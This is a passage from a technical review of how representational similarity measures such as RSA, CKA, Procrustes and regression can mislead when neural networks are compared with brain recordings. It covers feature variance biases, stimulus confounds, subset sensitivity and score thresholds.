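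It is hard to say how much an animal's behaviour depends on each signal in its brain, but a researcher can decide this in advance for an artificial network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The features were statistically independent and had separate outputs, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

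Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each feature explained, the same variance share as for $z$ above. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. The gap widened during training, as the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

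They also ran the decoding test from the start of this section. When they kept only the first two principal components, one of these networks still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

To check that the network used both signals, they computed the difference between the average activity with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference from the network's activity. This changed the network's answer about that feature but not its answer about the other, except when the shift was extremely large. Changing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if its two values lie closer together.

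The gap seems to arise partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap shrank but did not close.

The other reason for the gap is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two digits is 1, for example, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can look for each valid combination separately. These intermediate steps account for variance in the network's activity that a regression on the final answer misses. To include that variance, Lampinen and colleagues regressed activity on every possible pattern of the relevant digits. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but vanished when it had learned the hard one first. Part of the original gap therefore came from counting only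 the final answer as the feature.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the network gets less training on them, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a fraction $q$ of examples and moves activity by a fixed distance, the variance it produces is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This factor is 0.25 for a feature present in half the examples and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, the two frequencies used in the experiment.

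The direction of the bias is less predictable in other networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in standard convolutional networks. Shape accounted for the most in residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, although these networks also learned colour first. In the networks trained on digits, a common training algorithm combined with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. For a new network, measuring the variance shares is safer than guessing them from the difficulty of the features.

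These biases affect similarity scores. Using RSA, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. Cosine distances gave much the same results.

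Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use these results to argue against an assumption behind many neuroscience analyses, that the more variance a signal explains, the more important it is. The two features in these networks were equally important by construction, since each determined one output, but one explained about ten times as much variance as the other. This refutes the assumption as a general rule. They acknowledge that it is more speculative whether brains have the same bias towards simple features, because brains probably learn in other ways and also have to save energy.

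### When large components are enough

Low-variance dimensions are not necessarily important, and most of them may be noise. In the extreme case of the network with two outputs, at most two directions in the last layer can affect its answers. In the mouse visual cortex recordings, 97% of the variance along the largest shared dimension was reliable, compared with about 50% along the 50th and 9% along the 512th. A researcher should correct for noise before considering whether a small component carries the rule.

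The rest of the brain may also rely mainly on large signals, because a large difference in activity is easier to read with weak synapses and survives more noise. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar when they trained new classifiers on a network's activity to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Variance can therefore affect what a later stage learns to use, even if it doesn't measure what the current task needs.

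But a large signal can also have no effect downstream. Hennig et al. describe *neural redundancy*, in which different patterns of activity in one population produce the same activity in the next. This may be how an animal prepares a movement without making it. Variance alone can't show whether a dimension affects the next area, so finding out requires an intervention or simultaneous recordings from both areas.

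The leading components are enough for some variables. The first principal component of motor cortex activity predicts reaction time well. In the dots task, choice seems to be a much larger signal than motion or colour, since Mante and colleagues had to stretch the motion and colour axes relative to the choice axis in their plots. If a variable accounts for most of the activity along a leading component, a network that lacks that variable will get a low score on any of the common measures, including CKA.

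A decoding curve that levels off after one component doesn't quite establish that CKA would register the loss of the rule. The rule could be decodable from the first component yet explain only a tenth of its variance, with the rest coming from changes over time. A network could then match most of that component and still lack the rule. A researcher can check for this using $\rho_i^2$, which is also the fraction of component $i$'s variance that the variable explains. CKA can be trusted to register the loss if $\rho_1^2$ is 0.9, but not if it is 0.1.

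## Choosing stimuli that separate the task variable from what goes with it

A network can score well without encoding the task variable if it encodes another feature that varies with it across the stimuli. This can happen even when the task variable accounts for most of the variance in brain activity. A similarity score depends on which conditions produce similar activity in each system, and two different features can group the conditions the same way.

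Suppose an experiment uses ten pictures of animals, all with curved outlines, and ten pictures of tools, all with straight ones. The brain has one neuron, which responds +1 to animals and −1 to tools. The network has one unit, which responds +1 to curved outlines and −1 to straight ones. In both systems, the squared distance between two pictures is 0 if they come from the same group and 4 if they don't. RSA therefore gives a score of 1, as do the other four measures. A decoder can also read the category perfectly from the network's unit, even though that unit responds only to outlines.

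Now swap one of the animals for an animal with a straight outline, and one of the tools for a curved tool. The correlation $r$ between category and outline falls from 1 to 0.8. For two single-unit systems like these,

$$\text{CKA}=R^2=r^2,\qquad \text{NBS}=|r|,$$

so CKA falls to 0.64 and NBS to 0.80. If half the animals and half the tools have curved outlines, both scores are 0. Only the pictures have changed. At $r=1$ no whitening, noise correction or calibration can tell the two systems apart, because their response matrices are identical.

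With more than two categories, two different features can produce a high RSA score only if both separate the categories and place them at similar relative distances. Glossiness and shape would do this for balloons, light bulbs and dogs, since balloons resemble light bulbs in both respects and dogs resemble neither. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call such a pair of features a second-order confound, and they tested how much such a confound could raise a score.

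### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Their simplest simulation used 100 points in a plane, in two clusters. In one system, the similarity of two points depended on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters were far apart and separated by a wide angle, and the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), points in different clusters were still far apart but lay in nearly the same direction, and the correlation was low.

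Dujmović and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten categories of photographs. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered copies classified images perfectly when the pixel was present but performed near chance without it, so they had learned almost nothing else about the categories.

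The researchers chose pixel positions whose distances from each other matched, did not match, or reversed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the distances matched, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was close to the noise ceiling, about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for the other two arrangements, and low for all three when the test images had no added pixel.

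The same method worked with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images from eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a small white patch to each image and trained networks that relied entirely on the patch. When the patches were suitably placed, these networks matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on a large set of natural photographs and then on the images shown to the monkeys did.

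This shows that systems with entirely different features can get a high RSA score, but not how often that happens. The monkeys never saw the patches, and the researchers had searched for positions that fitted the monkeys' data. They had 16 coordinates to adjust, two for each of the eight positions in the plane, and only 28 distances between the eight categories to match.

In a further experiment with a more realistic arrangement, Dujmović and colleagues placed pixels by hand according to the hierarchy of six categories, without fitting the positions to any brain data. Animate categories were near each other, and faces were nearer to other faces than to bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random placements scored significantly lower. Colour, texture and shape probably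 follow the same hierarchy in many image sets, since a dog resembles a cat more than an aeroplane in all three. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether such confounds explain any published score.

When RSA is used to compare geometries, ignoring which stimulus features produce them is riskier than ignoring how information is distributed over individual neurons. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen have argued that ignoring the distribution over neurons is useful, and Dujmović and colleagues agree. A defender of RSA can also argue that geometry is what a downstream decoder can use. However, the pixel network and the brain have similar geometries on the tested images, and the similarity disappears when the pixels are removed. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues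 (2024) therefore argue for experiments that manipulate images to remove the confounds.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues address the broader debate about networks as models of human vision in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply to their critics. They report that many critics accepted that current networks explain psychological experiments poorly. The critics proposed remedies including more realistic training images, new training tasks and more biological constraints. Many also insisted that a serious model of vision must be able to process photographs, a requirement Bowers and colleagues reject. None of these arguments justifies inferring shared features from a high score, though better-trained networks might turn out to share more features with human vision.

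Stimuli can also make equivalent systems look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when inputs have symmetries, many codes can be functionally equivalent yet have different similarity tables.

### Background features in a real benchmark

The macaque images showed objects on random backgrounds, so the background did not predict the category. The background could still contribute to a similarity score, because both the brain and a network respond to it.

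Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, measured this contribution in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. They computed linear predictivity, as a squared correlation, on 168 pairs of held-out images. The network received either the same image as the monkey or an image of the same object in the same pose on a different background. Changing the background reduced the score by more than half in all four networks they tested.

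Backgrounds can cause such a drop even if they account for less than half of the predictable response. Suppose the response is the sum of independent object and background parts, the object part has a fraction $f$ of the variance, and the network predicts both parts perfectly. After the swap, the prediction has the right object part but the wrong background part, so its correlation with the response is $f$ and the score, the squared correlation, is $f^2$. The score halves when $f$ is 0.71, where backgrounds account for only 29% of the variance, though that is still too much for a score meant to measure object recognition.

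EEG recordings from people show a similar pattern. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural networks care deeply about object background* (2023) compared the recordings with four types of network, using identical objects on different scrambled backgrounds. It found that the networks predicted EEG activity mainly because of how both systems processed backgrounds, and less because of object category.

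### How much the choice of conditions can matter

Leaving out some conditions can change a score even without an obvious confound. It is usually hard to tell whether the new score is better or worse, because nobody knows how the conditions should be arranged. Vowels are an exception because the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel at a point in a plane, and standard signal processing can measure these resonances without using any of the models under comparison.

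Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used these positions as an independent reference for 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The representations included pretrained speech and audio models, simple unlearned spectral features, and untrained networks. For each representation, the researchers averaged activity over all instances of each vowel and used RSA to compare the averages with the reference. The median score was 0.90 for the pretrained models and 0.85 for the spectral features.

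To find out how much this kind of gap depends on the choice of vowels, they used one pretrained model and one set of spectral features and drew 500 random subsets of each size from the 28 English vowel categories.

| Vowels compared | Average gap between the two representations | Standard deviation across draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
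| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

Gaps measured with two random sets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 effect they were meant to measure. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the average gap by only 0.005.

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that which categories a researcher compares matters, not how many. This holds for the average gap, but the number still matters for any single study. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about a third of five-vowel studies would find the spectral features ahead, compared with fewer than one in a hundred 20-vowel studies. Part of this improvement is automatic, because any two sets of 20 vowels out of 28 share at least 12.

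The sensitivity to vowel choice persisted when the researchers excluded implausible sets. Among subsets about as spread out as real vowel inventories, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the gap. Four general statistics describing how the vowels covered the plane predicted the gap poorly, explaining only a tenth of the variation.

Grouping the stimuli more coarsely also favoured weaker representations. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03.

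Rankings were more stable than gaps. The rankings of all 27 representations correlated at 0.93 between two draws of 14 vowels. The correlation was 0.54 with five vowels and fell to 0.31 when the researchers left out the untrained networks and other controls.

None of these data come from brains, and the results on subsets and merging come from English alone, so the sizes of the effects may not generalize. Neural noise could make scores more variable, and pictures of objects differ in far more ways than vowels do. But with brain data too, every measure depends on the set of conditions it is computed on. A neuroscientist who averages trials into conditions also has to choose which trials to include and how to group them before computing any score. The comparison with macaque cortex used eight categories, which is in the range where the vowel results were unstable. If each row is a single stimulus,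 the researcher doesn't have to choose a grouping but still chooses which stimuli to include.

Recomputing a score on many random subsets of the conditions is therefore worthwhile. If two networks swap rank from one subset to the next, their ranking reflects the choice of stimuli more than a difference between the networks.

### Confounds in language

Comparisons between language models and brains usually rely on natural speech or text, which researchers can't control as closely as pictures. Many simple properties vary along with meaning, such as how fast words come, how long sentences are, and where in a sentence certain kinds of word tend to appear. If brain activity and model activity both follow one of these properties, a regression will predict one from the other regardless of what the model encodes about meaning. Feghhi et al. (2024) and Hadidi et al. (2025) raised this problem for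 confounds such as word position and sentence length.

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's prediction a simpler set of features could account for. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, did this for the language model LLaMA2-7B, using fMRI recordings of seven people listening to stories. For comparison, they scored each content word on 65 named properties, such as whether it relates to faces, motion or time. They fitted one regression with the model's activity, one with the properties and one with both, and computed

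$$\text{shared}=r^2_{\text{model}}+r^2_{\text{properties}}-r^2_{\text{both}}.$$

Each $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to a held-out story. Substituting the values gives $0.039+0.028-0.039=0.028$, so the properties could account for 71% of the variance that the language model explained.

This gives the prediction a more specific interpretation, but some of the 71% may still reflect how fast the speaker talked. Kolling and Toneva added up the property scores of all the words spoken during each scan of about two seconds, so the totals also rise when the speaker talks faster, and the regressions did not control for word rate. They did check that correlations among the 65 properties mostly reflected meaning, but this doesn't show which aspect of the scores predicted brain activity.

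*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used much stricter controls. A language model's features had to predict held-out brain activity better than a set of nuisance features, and better than the best of several altered feature sets. The altered sets included the model's own features shifted in time, random features with the same smoothness over time, and features from text in a shuffled order. Across three data sets, the model's features beat the nuisance features in 196 of 414 comparisons but passed the full test in none.

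This is weaker evidence against language models than it seems. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the held-out activity to begin with, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for a confound to explain. Some of the controls also preserve much of the linguistic information. One of the controls that most often scored highest permuted the model's layer labels, and another layer of the same model could encode much the same information about the text. A simulated signal did pass all of Jia's tests, so a positive result was possible, but the study provides little evidence about comparisons where the initial prediction is strong.

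### Designing the comparison

**Crossing the task variable with its strongest correlates removes those correlations.** Crossing two variables means using every combination of their values equally often. The dots task largely does this for the rule, since the same dots can appear under either rule. But if a square always signals the colour rule and a triangle the motion rule, the rule is perfectly confounded with cue shape. A better design would have two cues for each rule, adding a circle for the colour rule and a star for the motion rule.

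The analysis, as well as the stimuli, has to use the crossing. The macaque images had random backgrounds, yet the overall score still included them. Following Malhotra and Bowers, a researcher could compare the brain's response to the square with the network's response to the circle, and the brain's response to the triangle with the network's to the star. Any remaining match is unlikely to come from the shape of the cue.

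Full crossing quickly requires many conditions, since five two-valued variables already need 32. Many features of natural images can't be fully crossed at all. In such cases, Dujmović and colleagues suggest using the "controversial stimuli" of Golan and colleagues, chosen because different models make conflicting predictions about them. These stimuli separate the models under test, but they don't guard against a feature that nobody has thought of.

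Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining RSA with other measures such as CKA and regression. This can reveal differences in how the measures weight dimensions, but it can't separate perfectly confounded features, such as those in the animal pictures. Fitting weights to each model's features may not help either. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses from one model and compared it with another that shared most of its features. Fitting the weights improved both models' predictions of held-out data, but did not consistently make it easier to identify the model that had generated the responses.

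**Cross-validation should hold out whole conditions.** Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring time bins are similar. If a researcher holds out a random fifth of the 1,080 rows in the Mante data, about 96% of the held-out mid-trial bins will have at least one neighbour in the training set, and a regression can do well by interpolating between neighbours. Putting all 15 time bins from a condition in the same fold prevents this. With stories, the equivalent is to hold out an entire story, as Kolling and Toneva did. For RSA with models fitted to data, Schütt and colleagues describe cross-validation that holds out both subjects and conditions.

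Holding out conditions doesn't remove a confound that is present throughout the data set. If every animal is curved, the held-out animals are curved too. Holding out values of the confounding variable is more informative. For example, one can train a decoder to tell the square from the triangle and test it on the circle and the star. A decoder that learned only the shapes of the cues should fail this test.

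Before scoring a network, a researcher can build a nuisance model, which is a response matrix made only from the suspected confounds, such as outline and background for pictures, or word rate, word position and sentence length for speech. The nuisance model should go through the same steps as the network's activity, including any time delays, penalties and held-out folds. If it scores as high as the network, the network's score isn't evidence for anything beyond those confounds. For RSA, the nuisance model can be a table of distances between stimuli in a single property, such as brightness.

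If the network does better, the quantity to report is what it adds:

$$\text{gain}=R^2_{\text{nuisance + network}}-R^2_{\text{nuisance}}.$$

When outline and category have a correlation of 0.8 across the animal pictures, outline alone explains 64% of the variance of the brain's category neuron. A network that encodes category can add at most 36%, and one that encodes only outline adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.99, even a perfect category network could add only 2%, which would be hard to detect in a noisy recording.

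The gain can also understate what the network and the brain have in common. A brain may use outlines to recognise animals, and subtracting everything that outline predicts would then remove part of that mechanism along with the confound. Crossing outline and category, so that the two are uncorrelated across the pictures, avoids this trade-off and is therefore preferable to statistical correction whenever the experiment allows it.

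## Working out how high a score must be for a given dataset

Even when a researcher has chosen the stimuli well and corrected for noise and chance, whether a score of 0.8 is high enough to suggest that a network encodes the rule depends on the recordings as well as the measure. Cloos and colleagues found a way to test this for any particular recording. They gradually made artificial data more similar to the recording and checked along the way whether a decoder could read the task variable from the artificial data.

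### Turning noise into a copy of the recordings

The artificial data set $Y$ starts as random numbers from a standard normal distribution, in a table of the same shape as the recording $X$. Every measure in the experiment is differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how the score would change if any single entry of $Y$ rose slightly. Gradient ascent moves all the entries in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the calculation:

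$$Y\ \leftarrow\ Y+\eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{score}(X,Y)}{\partial Y},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Cloos and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each entry, and stopped when the score reached a fixed value close to 1.

Because there is no network here and no task to learn, the rule becomes decodable from $Y$ only if encoding it raises the score. If the score gets close to 1 and the rule is still hard to decode, a high score can't guarantee that the rule is encoded.

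Cloos and colleagues ran the procedure on five recordings from monkeys. Two were the dots recordings of Mante and of Siegel. The others came from Hatsopoulos, Xu and Amit (2007); Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015); and Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013).

| Recording | Brain area | Task | Variable decoded | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mante | Prefrontal cortex | Judging the colour or motion of dots | Rule (2 values) | 0.5 |
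| Siegel | Frontal eye field | Judging the colour or motion of dots | Rule (2 values) | 0.5 |
| Hatsopoulos | Primary motor cortex | Reaching from a central point | Reach direction (8 values) | 0.125 |
| Majaj | Inferior temporal cortex | Viewing objects | Object category (8 values) | 0.125 |
| Freeman | Primary and secondary visual cortex | Viewing textures and noise images | Texture or noise (2 values) | 0.5 |

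For recordings with several time bins, Cloos and colleagues averaged the decoding accuracy over the bins.

They optimised six scores in separate runs: linear CKA, angular CKA, NBS, the angular Procrustes score, unregularised linear regression without held-out data, and cross-validated ridge regression with a penalty of 100.

### The score at which the variable becomes decodable

To compare measures, Cloos and colleagues needed a point at which the copy encodes the variable about as well as the neurons do. They marked the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy achieved on the recording itself:

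$$a^*=a_{\text{chance}}+0.9\,(a_{\text{neural}}-a_{\text{chance}}).$$

If a decoder reads the rule from the neurons with an accuracy of 0.90, the copy meets the criterion at 0.86, whereas 90% of the neural accuracy would be 0.81. The paper also describes the criterion as 90% of the task information in the recording, but this isn't information in the technical sense. If the decoder's errors are equally common under both rules, an accuracy of 0.86 provides about 78% as many bits about the rule as an accuracy of 0.90.

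No single score met the criterion for every measure and recording. On the Mante recordings alone, the score needed to meet it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across the six measures. For angular Procrustes, Cloos and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.5 may be good for the Mante recordings, but that the Siegel recordings require one above 0.8. Both experiments used a dots task, and the decoded variable was the rule in both, so researchers can't carry a threshold over from one recording to another even when the tasks are closely matched.

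Some of the variation between measures comes only from their scales. For example, an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 is equivalent to an NBS of 0.71.

Scale also matters for a comparison in an earlier, shorter paper by Cloos and colleagues. When they raised CKA to 0.9 on the Siegel recordings, a decoder read all four task variables (rule, colour, motion and choice) less accurately from the copy than from the neurons. At an angular Procrustes score of 0.9, the copy encoded the variables as well as the neurons did. Cloos and colleagues note that although both scores run from 0 to 1, reaching 0.9 is a much stricter requirement for angular Procrustes. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.99, while a CKA of 0.9 is only 0.71 on the angular CKA scale.

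The results near the top of the scale don't have this problem. On the Siegel recordings, CKA and unregularised regression both came close to 1 while decoding accuracy for the rule was still clearly lower in the copy than in the neurons. No cut-off would have made either score a reliable sign that the copy encoded the rule as well as the neurons did.

Without held-out data, unregularised regression can score well by fitting noise. With 500 rows, for example, 300 columns of random numbers would explain about 60% of the variance.

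Cross-validation and a ridge penalty help, but not always enough. When Cloos and colleagues varied the penalty, some settings still gave high scores to copies that encoded the task variables less well than the neurons. One possible reason is that a fixed penalty's effect depends on the scale of the data. If every entry of $Y$ becomes ten times larger, a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 did before, so the optimiser can weaken the penalty by making $Y$ larger. How the researcher divides the data also matters. Cloos and colleagues describe their cross-validation as a test across conditions, but they also say they split the data after joining conditions and time bins into one list of rows. If the folds split up conditions, neighbouring time bins in the training and test sets could have raised the held-out score.

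For every measure, decoding from the copy rose above chance once the score was high enough. On some recordings, the decoder read the variable more accurately from the copy than from the original neurons. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the copy was a cleaned-up version of the recording, in which the optimisation had reproduced the large components and left out small, noisy ones. But removing the low-variance components from the recordings did not account for the result, which remains unexplained. The result shows that neural decoding accuracy isn't an upper limit on what a decoder could achieve with similar data, so matching that accuracy doesn't prove that the copy encodes the variable in the same way as the neurons.

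### The order in which components appear

To see which parts of the recording the optimisation reproduced, Cloos and colleagues measured how well a linear regression on $Y$ predicted the activity along each of the recording's principal components. Each component's $R^2$ rises during the optimisation, and they recorded the similarity score at which that $R^2$ reached halfway between its starting value and its maximum.

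The copy always reproduced the largest component first, but how much later it reproduced the small ones depended on the measure. In the Mante data, it reproduced a component with 1% of the variance at a much lower score on angular Procrustes than on CKA, with angular CKA in between.

The gradients help explain this order. For component $i$, let $u_i$ be the column that holds its activity across conditions, and $\lambda_i=s_i^2$ its eigenvalue. The numerator of CKA is $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$, and its gradient along that component is

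$$u_i^\top\,\frac{\partial\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\partial Y}=2\lambda_i\,u_i^\top Y.$$

Under CKA, the upward pull on a component is therefore proportional to both its variance and how much of it the copy already contains. For the numerator of NBS, the pull has size $s_i$ whatever the copy contains. A component with 1% of another's variance begins with about a hundredth of the other's pull under CKA, but a tenth under NBS, so the large components get much further ahead early on under CKA. The denominators counteract growth in components that the copy already contains, so the small ones can catch up later.

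To demonstrate the effect, Cloos and colleagues built a two-dimensional reference data set based on the Mante recordings. It follows the population's activity over time in six conditions and encodes the monkey's choice and the motion of the dots. As the optimisation raised the score, the initial noise took on the curves of the reference data. The second component appeared early with angular Procrustes, but only at high scores with CKA, angular CKA and regression.

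Cloos and colleagues then set the second component's variance to 1, 0.34, 0.12 and 0.01 times that of the first. When the variances were equal, the copy acquired both components at about the same rate under every measure. The smaller the second component was, the longer the copy lacked it under CKA and regression.

In this setting, a copy that contains only the first component gets the highest scores possible without the second. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the second component's variance to the first's, that copy scores $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ on CKA, $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ on NBS and $1/(1+\rho)$ on pooled $R^2$.

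| Variance of second component relative to first | CKA | Angular CKA | Linear predictivity | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In the last row, an optimiser that stops at a CKA of 0.99 has no need to reproduce the second component at all.

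Cloos and colleagues also replaced the neural recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance along each principal component. The components appeared at nearly the same scores as before. They found this surprising, but for most of the measures it follows largely from the mathematics. If the same rotation $R$ mixes the rows of both tables, then $(RX)^\top(RY)=X^\top Y$, so CKA and NBS don't change. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so it is an equally good starting point for $X$ and for $RX$. The optimisation path therefore depends almost entirely on the components' variances. The match isn't exact because Adam adapts its steps entry by entry. The argument also doesn't cover cross-validated ridge regression, where rotating the rows would mix training and test data.

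A researcher can therefore use the variance shares alone to predict roughly which components a given score requires. To predict when the rule becomes decodable, the researcher also needs to know which components encode it. Decoding the rule from a growing number of components measures this.

### How far one score limits another

The same optimiser can look for data that score high on one measure and low on another. Cloos and colleagues chose a target for each of two scores, $A$ and $B$, and minimised the total distance from the targets:

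$$\min_Y\ \big|\text{score}_A(X,Y)-t_A\big|+\big|\text{score}_B(X,Y)-t_B\big|.$$

They repeated this for a grid of targets, using the Siegel recordings as $X$, and recorded every pair of scores the copies passed through. The outer edge of these paths approximates the limits on which scores can occur together.

When the angular Procrustes score was 0.9, CKA was always above 0.9, but when CKA was 0.9, the angular Procrustes score could vary widely. This agrees with the proof that a small Procrustes distance limits the average difference in decoding.

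A high angular Procrustes score also guaranteed a high score on unregularised regression. Rotating and rescaling the network's activity is one of the linear maps available to the regression, and the best such map explains a share $\text{NBS}^2$ of the variance. Regression can't do worse than that on the data used to fit it, so an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guarantees an $R^2$ of at least 0.976. A high regression score doesn't guarantee a high angular Procrustes score, because regression can undo stretching and ignore irrelevant activity, which a rotation can't do.

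Cross-validated ridge regression and angular Procrustes scores could take almost any pair of values. For example, multiplying an exact copy of the recording by a tiny constant leaves its angular Procrustes score at 1, but the fixed penalty then shrinks the regression's predictions almost to zero. Scaling every dataset to the same total variance before the regression prevents this.

This method also produced the earlier finding that CKA can diverge from common forms of RSA. Two versions of RSA could also diverge from each other, even though both used Euclidean distances and differed only in whether they compared the distance tables by cosine or correlation. If a paper reports only "RSA" without specifying the version, readers therefore can't tell what a high score would imply about the other measures.

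These ranges describe which pairs of scores are possible, but pairs near the edge may be rare among real networks. If no copy reached a pair of target scores, that suggests the pair is impossible but doesn't prove it, because the optimiser may have failed to find a copy that does.

### Trained networks and two baselines

For the Mante and Siegel recordings, Cloos and colleagues also scored recurrent networks that had learned the task. The networks covered three architectures and three nonlinearities (functions that turn a unit's total input into its activity). One architecture was the long short-term memory network, a standard design with gates that control what it stores. The other two were simpler continuous-time networks that differed in where they applied the nonlinearity.

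The ranking of these networks depended on whether the measure was angular Procrustes, CKA or ridge regression. To judge whether any network did well, Cloos and colleagues added two reference scores computed from the recordings alone.

The *neuron-split baseline* is the score obtained by splitting the recorded neurons into two groups and treating one as a model of the other. A network that reaches this score is as similar to the recorded neurons as the two groups are to each other.

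The *condition-average baseline* averages each neuron's activity over all trials and conditions, keeping its changes over time, and compares the result with the original recording. The averaged data contain no information about the rule, the dots or the choice, so a network's score is evidence that it encodes any of these only if the score exceeds the baseline's.

The measures also disagreed on whether the networks were above or below these baselines. The condition-average baseline can vary widely between measures. In an earlier example, one component held half the variance and fifty components held 1% each. Suppose the large component is a signal common to all conditions, and the fifty small ones carry every difference between conditions. The baseline is then 0.99 for CKA, 0.71 for NBS, and 0.50 for both pooled linear predictivity and angular Procrustes. On such data, a CKA of 0.98 would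 be lower than the score of a model with no task information.

The neuron-split baseline can be too strict, because neurons in the same animal may share activity that no outside model could predict. It can also be too lenient, because both groups of neurons contain noise, whereas a network may contain none. Suppose each group's activity has only one dimension, and 64% of its variance is signal common to both groups, while the rest is independent noise. The two groups would correlate at 0.64, but a noise-free model of the signal would correlate with either group at 0.80, so a model that only matched the baseline would still be well short of perfect.

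*Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) reports Procrustes distances for this baseline, for trained networks and for the same kind of network before training. The paper uses three recordings, including one from a reaching task that Sussillo and colleagues published in 2015. The table converts the distances to the 0-to-1 angular Procrustes score. The last column gives the improvement from training as a percentage of the gap between untrained networks and other neurons.

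| Recording | Other neurons | Trained network | Untrained network | Gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatsopoulos (reaching) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 104% |
| Sussillo (reaching) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 74% |
| Mante (dots) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 82% |

The network for the Mante recordings has a much lower raw score than the one for the Sussillo recordings. But even other neurons from the Mante data reach only 0.55, and training closed more of the gap between the network and other neurons for Mante than for Sussillo. The remaining gap was statistically significant for the Sussillo and Mante recordings but not for the Hatsopoulos recordings.

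The untrained network's score of 0.49 on the Mante data is also very close to the 0.5 that Cloos and colleagues suggest as a good score. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Liu and colleagues used only about half the neurons for these figures. Still, reaching a threshold derived from optimised noise can't establish that a network has learned the task. A network that switches between rules must receive the cue as an input, so its activity can differ between the rules before any training.

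Features of a network that have little to do with its behaviour can also change the score. On the Sussillo recordings, Liu and colleagues compared equally accurate networks and found angular Procrustes scores from 0.71 to 0.75, depending only on the size of their initial weights. That range is about two thirds of the difference between trained and untrained networks in the table. Replacing the standard training algorithm with a more biologically plausible one had little effect on the score.

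Researchers still use similarity to the Mante recordings as evidence for new methods. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists "strong neural data similarity" on these recordings among the advantages of its training algorithm. To judge whether a similarity is strong, readers need to compare it with scores for other neurons, an untrained network and the condition average.

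### What follows for real networks

One could reasonably object that the failures might never occur in practice, because optimised noise differs from any network that a researcher would seriously propose as a model of the brain. A trained network has to solve the task, which rules out many of the solutions open to an optimiser that only has to raise a score.

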